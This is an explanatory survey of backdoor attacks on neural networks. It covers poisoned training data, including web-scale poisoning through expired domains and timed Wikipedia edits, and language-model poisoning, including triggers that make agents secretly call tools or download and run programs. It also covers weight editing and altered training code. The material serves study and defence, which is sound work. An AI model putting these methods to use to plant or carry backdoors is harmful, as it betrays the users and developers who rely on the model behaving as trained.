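# Backdoors in neural networks: what hardware faults, altered models and poisoned data each require of an attacker

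## What a backdoor is and how a threat model describes the attacker

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends more on a large set of numbers, its weights, than on rules that a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until most outputs are correct. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) describe a face-recognition system that works normally except that it identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator.

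Gao and colleagues trace neural-network backdoors back to 2013, but research began to grow rapidly in 2017, the year of BadNets, the first attack to plant one through poisoned training data. An attacker can also change the finished model, cause memory or processor errors while the model runs, or alter the chip itself. Many papers on hardware attacks use "trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor".

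### Definition

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Let f be the model before the attack and f* the model after it. Let x be an ordinary input whose correct label is y, and let t be the label the attacker wants. A backdoor then means that, for nearly all inputs:

f*(x) = y

f*(x + trigger) = t

f(x + trigger) = y

The backdoored model gives the correct answer on clean inputs, which keeps the backdoor hidden, and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. The condition on f is that the unaltered model still gets the triggered input right, so the error is caused by the attacker's alteration and not by the pattern alone. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) includes this condition in its account of the standard case.

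Real models make mistakes, so "nearly all" needs a definition. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) defines an attack as successful if the poisoned model's errors on clean data and on triggered data are each of no larger order than a cleanly trained model's error on clean data.

The target need not be a single label, and the attacker need not add the trigger to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside its main one. They built a model that reads two-digit numbers but adds the digits when one pixel pattern is present and multiplies them when another is, so it outputs 10 or 21 for an image of 73. They also built a film-review classifier that labels any review positive if it mentions the director Ed Wood. Nobody has to tamper with the reviews, because some reviewers will mention him anyway.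 Inputs that already contain the trigger must be rare, though, because the two tasks conflict on them, and if they were common, the model would be less accurate on its main task.

### What the success rates measure

Nearly every backdoor paper reports two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

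Papers differ on whether the attack success rate should count test inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, excludes them, while the definition in Gao and colleagues includes them. If they are included and there are ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger would still score 10%.

Accuracy on clean data is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared several classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Attack success rates ranged from 96.67% to 100%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on MNIST. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for a linear support vector machine at a 20% poisoning rate. Both datasets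 are small and easy, but an owner who tested only on clean data would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

A high attack success rate can mislead in the other direction, because the trigger may cause most of the errors without the backdoor. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an attacker wants a road-sign classifier to label other signs "speed limit 80". The attacker adds a carefully computed sticker to each of 1,000 test photographs of other signs, and the backdoored model labels 950 of them "speed limit 80", a success rate of 95%. If the model as it was before the attack gives 900 of the same stickered photographs that label, the trigger-only rate is 90%, and the backdoor has added five percentage points. A plain yellow square that scores 85% on the backdoored model and 1% on the unaltered one has a lower success rate, but the backdoor accounts for 84 percentage points of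 it.

This happens in practice, because a pattern computed to fool one network often fools other, unaltered networks. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested triggers computed on four different networks. They succeeded between 40.89% and 75.52% of the time on a clean classifier, and between 81.57% and 96.82% of the time on one with 1% of its training data poisoned. Poisoning raised the success rate by 34.35 percentage points on average. The gain was smallest, at 21 points, for the trigger computed on a network of the same design as the victim's, because that trigger already succeeded 75.52% of the time on the clean classifier, compared with 96.52% on the poisoned one.

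Triggers that the attacker picks arbitrarily usually do better on this test. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the share of triggered pictures labelled "hen" rose from 0% in the clean model to 99% in the backdoored one. Their film-review backdoor rose from 53% to 98%, presumably starting high because many reviews are positive anyway. For text, *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that much of the apparent power of stealthy triggers did not come from the backdoor, and proposes measuring strength as the difference between the poisoned and the clean model.

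An older control, used in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, measures how often a wrong trigger activates the backdoor, which should never happen. This shows whether the backdoor responds only to its own trigger, but not how often the right trigger would work on a model without a backdoor. Comparing routes requires this trigger-only rate, because the attacker's access accounts only for the gain above it.

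### Two attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. The alteration usually works on only one input. A universal adversarial patch works on many, and Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor because it exploits a weakness that already exists in the clean model. The attacker is therefore limited to patches the model is already vulnerable to, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose almost anything as the trigger.

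Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the usual pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch but requires the attacker to change the model as well as the input. Their comparison, shortened here, shows what the attacker gains from the extra access.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Changes the model? | Must reach the input at run time? | Small pattern for all inputs? | Complex behaviour? |
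|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial patch | can query the model | no | yes | no | no |
| Data poisoning | changes data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trojaning (training or editing the model directly) | changes the model | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Blind code poisoning | changes training code | yes | optional | yes | yes |

The bottom row is the paper's own attack, and the table makes it look a little better than it should. The paper mentions a concurrent poisoning attack by Jagielski and colleagues whose trigger features already occur in ordinary inputs, and it cites trojaning work in which the model switches between tasks. Some of the entries therefore describe what researchers had mostly done by 2020, not hard limits. The rows on access and on changing the model are the ones worth keeping.

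Attacks that only lower accuracy have a different goal from backdoors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It separates availability attacks, which stop people from relying on a system, from integrity attacks, which make the system produce the outputs an attacker wants. Backdoors are integrity attacks. Availability poisoning usually shows up in routine monitoring because accuracy falls for everybody. The same distinction applies to hardware attacks, where flipping bits in a model's weights until it misclassifies everything breaks the model but does not give it a backdoor.

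### Where an attacker can write

Many people handle a model or its data between the start of data collection and the first prediction. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps this path and marks 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The path is grouped into broader stages below, with the people who might be involved at each.

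| Stage | What an attacker could change | Who might be in position |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preparation | examples, labels, cleaning and preprocessing steps, the order in which examples reach training | data supplier |
| Design and training | architecture, starting weights, training settings, training code | a firm hired to train the model, a contributor to a software library |
| Storage and distribution | the finished weights | model supplier, anyone who can write to the file |
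| Compression and compilation | the conversion to smaller numbers, the compiler, the machine code | supplier of compilers or ready-compiled models |
| Loading and running | weights in memory, the software that runs the model, the operating system | another user of the same machine, a person at the device |
| Chip | the circuits themselves | chip designer or manufacturer |

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster. Clifford and colleagues cite a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is quantised. Compilation translates the network into instructions for a particular processor, and the compiled program can compute something different from the original network even when the weights are unchanged.

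The map has entries for the hardware and the operating system but none for the weights in memory. Gao and colleagues describe an attack on those weights, in which the attacker and the victim run separate programs on one server. The victim loads a model, and the attacker flips bits in its weights through Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips triggered by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Training also uses memory and processors, so an attacker who can cause errors in them can act either during training or after the model is loaded.

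The order of the stages matters because a check can only detect tampering that happened before it. Checking the dataset doesn't show whether the compiler has been altered, and checking the weights file doesn't show whether the copy in memory will still be correct an hour later. Clifford and colleagues also argue that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They tested only one attack, on a compiler, so it is unclear how far the claim extends to other stages.

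### Five questions for every attack

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what they can change and when, and what they want to achieve. For systems that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker using six capabilities. The attacker may control some of the training data, control the model's parameters, alter the inputs at test time, alter the source code, or send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

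None of the six capabilities is about hardware. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to the older taxonomies of computer security. That division is reasonable but awkward here, because "control of the model" could cover both flipping a weight in memory and uploading a doctored model to a public website, two attacks whose practical demands have almost nothing in common. The first attacker needs to be on the victim's server while the model runs, while the second needs the victim to download a file.

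The taxonomy also describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both training and test data. This description fits BadNets, but it doesn't fit the Ed Wood backdoor, where the attacker controls neither the training set nor the reviews, or a backdoor that an attacker writes into memory after training.

To compare such different routes, it helps to put the same five questions to each attack.

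1. What does the attacker change? It may be training examples, weights, code, a compiled program, bits in memory or a circuit.
2. When does the change happen, and how long does it last? A poisoned dataset does its work before the model exists. A changed bit in memory may disappear when the program reloads the weights.
3. What must the attacker know? White-box knowledge here means the architecture and the exact weights. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more strictly, for full knowledge of the system including its training data, and would file an attacker who has the weights but not the data under "gray-box".
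4. What position must the attacker hold? The candidates are a data supplier, a model supplier (including whoever supplies its code or compiler), a user of the same machine, a person at the device, and a chip maker.
5. How does the trigger reach the model? The attacker may edit a digital file, place an object in front of a camera, or wait for an ordinary user to supply the pattern by chance.

To plant the Ed Wood backdoor, the attacker has the access of a contributor to a software library. Before training starts, they change the code that computes the training loss, the number the training algorithm uses to measure how wrong the network is. The backdoor stays in the finished weights. The attacker has to know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but never sees the training set or the resulting model. The public supplies the trigger.

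Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrast this with attacks in which hostile code runs beside the model and rewrites its weights during use. They call such attacks "exceptionally strong", meaning that they assume a great deal of access. The attacker doesn't need to influence training, but must have code running on the victim's machine at the right time. The attacker must also still deliver the trigger, and someone who can rewrite weights in memory may have no way to place an object in front of the camera.

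## Data poisoning: what an attacker needs who can only supply training examples

An attacker who poisons training data supplies examples but never touches the model. Somebody else trains on those examples, and ordinary training puts the backdoor into the weights. Poisoning is a natural baseline for the other routes because it requires very little access. However, the attacker has almost no control over what happens after supplying the data.

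### How triggered examples turn into a backdoor

In the simplest version, the attacker copies some ordinary training examples, adds the trigger to each copy and changes its label to the target label t. The copies go into the training set next to the originals. Training then searches for weights that make this total small:

sum of L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + sum of L(f(x + trigger), t) over the poisoned examples

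Here L is the training loss.

Suppose the training set contains a handwritten 7 twice, once untouched with the label 7 and once with a bright pixel in the corner and the label 8. The two pictures differ only in that pixel, so the model can fit both labels only by reacting to it. The other poisoned pictures show various digits and share only the pixel and the label 8. The model can fit them much more easily by learning that the pixel means 8 than by memorising each picture as an exception.

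A simplified example shows why the model stays accurate on clean inputs. Let c be the brightness of the corner pixel, which is 0 in every ordinary picture and 1 in every triggered one. Suppose the model's score for "8" includes a term w × c, where the weight w starts near zero. Each poisoned example makes the training algorithm increase w, because a higher score for "8" lowers the loss. On a clean example c is 0, so w has no effect on the score and training doesn't change it. Eventually w is large enough to outweigh the rest of the picture whenever the pixel is lit. The poisoned examples also change the other weights a little, since some of them are 7s labelled 8, but the clean 7s counteract those changes.

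Deep networks don't separate the two jobs this neatly. Still, the first researchers to look inside a poisoned network found something close to it.

### BadNets: a dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used this trigger, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits, after checking that the corner was always dark in the originals. The paper tested all 90 combinations of one source digit and one target digit. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to make the network classify every digit as the next one up, and this failed on only 0.56% of triggered images.

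The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards. Adding more of these images made the backdoor more reliable but also increased the network's error on clean images. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

Their second experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoor was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. It did so for 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

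Average clean accuracy stayed close to the baseline of 90.0%, with the bomb network lowest at 87.1%. But the bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell much further, from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who compared its accuracy on each class with that of an honestly trained network might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also ran a version in which the yellow square makes the network choose a random wrong label. As a control, they tested the unaltered network on signs with the square. It labeled 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network, so the square alone explains only a small part of the errors.

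The attacker in *BadNets* is the firm that the victim hires to train a network, so it controls much more than the training data. The victim chooses the architecture and tests the finished network on examples withheld from the firm. In between, the firm may do anything, including changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used this freedom in some of their digit experiments, where training converged only after they changed the step size (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples each update uses).

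*BadNets* also tests whether a backdoor survives retraining. In this test, a user downloads the American sign network and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on triggered ones. Multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 strengthened the backdoor, cutting accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. An attacker who supplies only data could not change the weights this way. Although *BadNets* uses poisoning to create the backdoor, its attacker is in the position of a model supplier.

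### An attacker who can only add examples

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, from later the same year, studies an attacker without these privileges. Xinyun Chen and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the architecture, sees none of the existing training data, has no access to the training process, and can only slip in a few labelled examples. In their scenario, a company uses face recognition to open its doors, and the attacker belongs to the team that collects the photographs.

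In tests on a training set of about 600,000 images, five poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor that responds to a single image and to inputs that closely resemble it. When the trigger was a pattern that can appear on many different inputs, about 50 examples were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. The trigger can also be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses that makes the system identify anyone wearing them as the target employee.

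Fifty examples in 600,000 is less than 0.01% of the data, compared with 10% in the digit experiments of *BadNets*. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result makes it plausible that a single insider could carry out the attack, provided they can choose the labels.

### Poisoning without wrong labels

Dirty-label poisoning, the ordinary kind, uses wrong labels. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who inspects it. Mislabelling also requires access to the labelling process, which many data suppliers don't have, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Clean-label poisoning avoids both problems. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defines it as poisoning in which every poisoned input keeps a label that is correct for its content.

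Suppose the target class is "bird". The attacker can put the trigger only on pictures of birds that are already labelled "bird". The network can recognise these pictures by their wings and feathers, so learning the trigger would do little to reduce its error. In the simplified model above, an example increases w only to the extent that the model's output for it is still wrong.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) solves this by making the birds harder for a network to recognise. The attacker alters each picture slightly, so that a person still sees a bird, and then adds the trigger. The trigger is now the easiest clue to the label, so the network learns to use it. When the attacker later puts the trigger on a picture of a dog, the network classifies it as a bird.

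*Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) gives the formula for the altered picture:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ₂), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the new picture close to the original x. The weights θ₂ belong to a surrogate, a second network that the attacker uses because they can't see the victim's network. The method therefore depends on pictures that are hard for one network to classify also being hard for another.

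Other variants keep the trigger out of the training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes one in which the attacker adjusts ordinary pictures of the target class until a network represents them internally much as it represents pictures containing the trigger. Text can also be poisoned with sentences that contain none of the trigger words. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) shows a related attack on chat models, in which poisoned examples contain only a word of agreement such as "Sure" and nothing harmful, yet can lead the fine-tuned model to continue with harmful text.

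According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks, which disguise poisoned examples by keeping their labels correct, generally need a higher share of poisoned data and still succeed less often. The gap may be closing, since the 2025 survey cites a clean-label attack with high success at very small poisoning rates.

### Getting into a dataset from outside

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works at the victim's company. Most poisoning papers don't explain how the attacker gets examples into the training data at all. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider can do it.

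The first attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves. Some of the domains have expired since the list was compiled, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler of the dataset and the person who downloads it later see different content.

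"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, the shares given in the paper's text and table differ slightly, but both are at least 0.01% for every dataset examined. Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

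To see whether anyone still downloads these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served an error message instead of pictures. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack, and found none.

An attacker with an expired domain controls the picture but not the caption. The poison need not be clean-label, because the attacker can pick a caption that already names the target class and put an unrelated picture under it. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture as the intended class 60% of the time. Attempts to get a chosen picture classified as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the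 time. Domains costing $1,000 in total can therefore supply enough data to change a model's behaviour on one picture. Neither test used a trigger, so the results don't show how well a backdoor would work.

The second way to supply poisoned examples is to edit Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but training sets draw on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia took on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when the snapshot will reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just beforehand. The change stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverses it soon afterwards. Allowing for how long reversals take, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the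 highest was 25.3%. These figures assume that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker's accounts or limit how fast they can edit, so they are a better measure of how predictable the snapshots were than of how much a real attack would poison.

The prices are also from 2023. After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets published a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, which lets downloaders discard any image that has changed. Anyone who runs this check is protected against the first route.

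### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier work on poisoning language models usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that larger models should be safer because they train on more data. A large language model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker would have to write and place tens of millions of tokens to supply even 0.01% of them.

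Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

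Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text that each model produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

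The simplified model suggests that more clean text doesn't help because it doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the response. This explanation is incomplete, because when Souly and colleagues continued training another model on clean text alone, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly faded. They also found that each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into the same training step, and they suspect that the number of separate updates matters.

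The pattern held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

The study doesn't support using 250 documents as a general figure for planting backdoors in language models. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and whether the backdoor would survive the training that a commercial model receives after pretraining.

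Work from 2026 confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but differs on how many are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean examples helped the attacker, because with too few of them the model misbehaved even without the trigger.

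The trigger can also be too complicated to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of several strings that must all appear in the input. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target error rate within 10,000 samples, and with ten, most failed.

### From a web page to a finished model

A document on the web is not yet a training example. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

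P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the other two, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through the filters used to build an open training set. They posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for protection against spam bots.

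At those odds, an attacker would need to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The paper describes this as feasible with automated posting. However, the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would be as effective as 250 of the longer documents.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which is a further obstacle for the gibberish backdoor in particular. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but kept about two-thirds of the poison containing a factual-sounding claim.

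The effect of poisoned data must also last through later training. Graf and colleagues tested this with text that promotes one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When such text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of its bias, which suggests that fine-tuning removes the effect more easily from larger models.

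Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a real backdoor, which was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent that types commands into a terminal, using only clean data from example conversations, human preferences and terminal tasks.

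The experiment tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which occurs naturally on the target company's computers. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
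|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned models never issued the command, even when given the trigger, so the whole effect comes from the poison. The rate for a single attempt is lower than these figures, but an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times.

The results above came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. Sample conversations that showed the behaviour directly reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule in the prose as a fact, which clean training never contradicts, but learns the behaviour in the conversations as a habit, which other conversations overwrite.

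That may also be why their result differs from that of Graf and colleagues. A preference between two companies can come up in any conversation, so general fine-tuning can shift it, whereas clean data will rarely include a backdoor's trigger. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, since 0.1% of the corpus is about 500,000 documents by the paper's conversion. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A backdoor that survives the training that turns a model into an agent, and does something useful for the attacker, seems to require many more poisoned documents than one that makes a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish.

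### The poisoner's answers to the five questions

1. **What does the attacker change?** Only training examples. An insider may control both inputs and labels, while the buyer of an expired domain controls the picture and has to work with the caption that is there.
2. **When, and for how long?** The change comes before training, and its effect sits in the weights. Every copy of the model carries it, and reloading the model doesn't remove it. Further training may weaken it.
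3. **What must the attacker know?** Neither the architecture nor the weights. Chen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the existing data either. A clean-label attacker needs a surrogate network, and a Wikipedia attacker needs the snapshot schedule.
4. **What position must they hold?** That of a data supplier, which can mean an employee, a contractor or a stranger who can edit a web page. They need no access to the victim's machines.
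5. **How does the trigger reach the model?** The attacker wears the glasses or puts up the sticker, or chooses a trigger that the victim's own files will supply.

The poisoner needs little, but the victim controls the rest of the process. The victim decides which pages to collect and how to filter them, and may later search the data for poison or try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. The victim also chooses the training settings. When a backdoor in *BadNets* didn't train properly, Gu and colleagues changed the step size, but someone who has only posted text on a website can't do that.

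Training on the right poisoned data may still fail to produce a working backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with the rare-string trigger three times at the same poisoning rate, changing only the random starting conditions. The average success rate was 10.5%, but one run reached 20.0%, so the other two must have been much lower. An attacker can test the poison on a small model of their own, but the victim trains the real one, so the attacker can't tell whether the poison worked until they can try the trigger on the finished model. Some hardware papers cite this uncertainty as a reason to consider poisoning the less practical method.

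## Changing the model directly: weights, architecture, training code and compiler

In model-level manipulation, someone who trains, packages or stores a model adds a backdoor by changing the weights, the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the training code or the compiled program. The attacker doesn't need a poisoned dataset, but does need a place in the supply chain or write access to a file that the victim will use.

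### Building the backdoor by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by changing their weights, without further training. They assume the attacker is either a firm hired to train the model or someone who downloads a published model and passes on an altered copy. The attacker knows every weight and needs 50 to 250 example inputs, but not the original training data.

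The method works because trained networks have spare capacity. Hong and colleagues switched off parts of a network one at a time and found that about 90% of its filters, the small pattern detectors in its early layers, could individually be changed at a cost of less than 5% in accuracy. The attacker turns some of these spare parts into a path from the trigger to the target label:

1. They replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly wherever the image matches it.
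2. In later layers, they pick neurons that react differently to clean and triggered images and enlarge the incoming weights until the two sets of responses barely overlap.
3. They lower each chosen neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that it outputs zero on clean images.
4. They strengthen the connections from these neurons to the score for the target label.

In an invented example, suppose a chosen neuron receives at most 3 from clean images and at least 10 from triggered ones. With a bias of −3, it outputs 0 for every clean image and at least 7 for a triggered one. A connection with weight 4 then adds at least 28 to the target's score when the trigger is present, and nothing otherwise. The bias also protects the backdoor from later training on clean images, because as long as the neuron outputs 0 on them, they produce no gradient for its incoming weights.

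Across four image tasks, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 50 examples were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result. The work took between a few minutes and an hour. For the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition networks, the attacker also computed the trigger to activate the chosen neurons. Such a trigger might partly fool an unaltered network too, and the main results don't include the success rate for the trigger alone.

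The evidence is mixed on whether handcrafted backdoors survive retraining. Hong and colleagues retrained their models on clean images from the same task for five epochs (passes through the data), and the backdoors' success rate fell by at most about 11 points. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retrained a German traffic-sign classifier on Belgian signs, and the handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch. This may be because the bias protects a neuron only while clean images leave that neuron at zero, and images from a new dataset may not.

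### Editing a language model

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted a technique that researchers use to correct individual facts in a language model. It treats part of a layer as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, through a weight matrix W:

W k = v

For the sentence "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads the model to produce "Tim Cook". Changing W changes what the model retrieves for that key.

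A trigger needs several keys, because the model represents the same word differently in different sentences. Li and colleagues insert the rare word "tq" into 15 sentences and take one key from each. They then look for a change Δ that makes this total small:

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

K and V are the keys and values already stored in the model, so the first term preserves the model's knowledge. The second term stores the backdoor by linking the trigger keys K_b to values V_b that produce the attacker's output. Li and colleagues found this hard to solve directly, so they calculate the change in two parts, one from sentences with the trigger and one from the same sentences without it.

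On a film-review task, the trigger produced the answer "negative" 100% of the time in edited versions of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and 0% of the time in the originals. The edit took 120 seconds for GPT-2-XL and 380 for GPT-J, and changed about 2% of GPT-2-XL's weights. After the edited models were fine-tuned on the full clean training set, the trigger still worked 100% of the time in GPT-2-XL and 89.34% of the time in GPT-J.

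The edit left GPT-2-XL's accuracy on clean reviews unchanged at 57.80%, but this is weak evidence of stealth because guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. Stronger evidence comes from prompts with a few worked examples, where accuracy was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after.

Both weight attacks leave the training data clean, but the weights file differs from the one the original developer published, so a victim with a trusted copy or a signature can detect the substitution unless the attacker is the developer. Changing bits in memory achieves a similar result without altering the file, but the attacker has much less freedom to choose which weights change.

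### Training code that makes its own poison

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the altered loss code makes the victim's own training run write the backdoor. For each batch of examples, this code makes copies with the trigger and the attacker's labels, then combines the losses:

loss = α₀ × (loss on the main task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

This is close to the total that training minimises in ordinary poisoning, but the poisoned examples exist only in memory during training, so a search of the dataset would not find them.

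α₀ and α₁ are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model performs worse on its main task. The attacker can't tune these numbers because they never see the data or the model, so the code computes them during training. It calculates each task's gradient, which gives the direction in which that task would move the weights, then picks the α₀ and α₁ that give the shortest weighted combination of the two gradients. This keeps either task from dominating when the gradients point in opposite directions.

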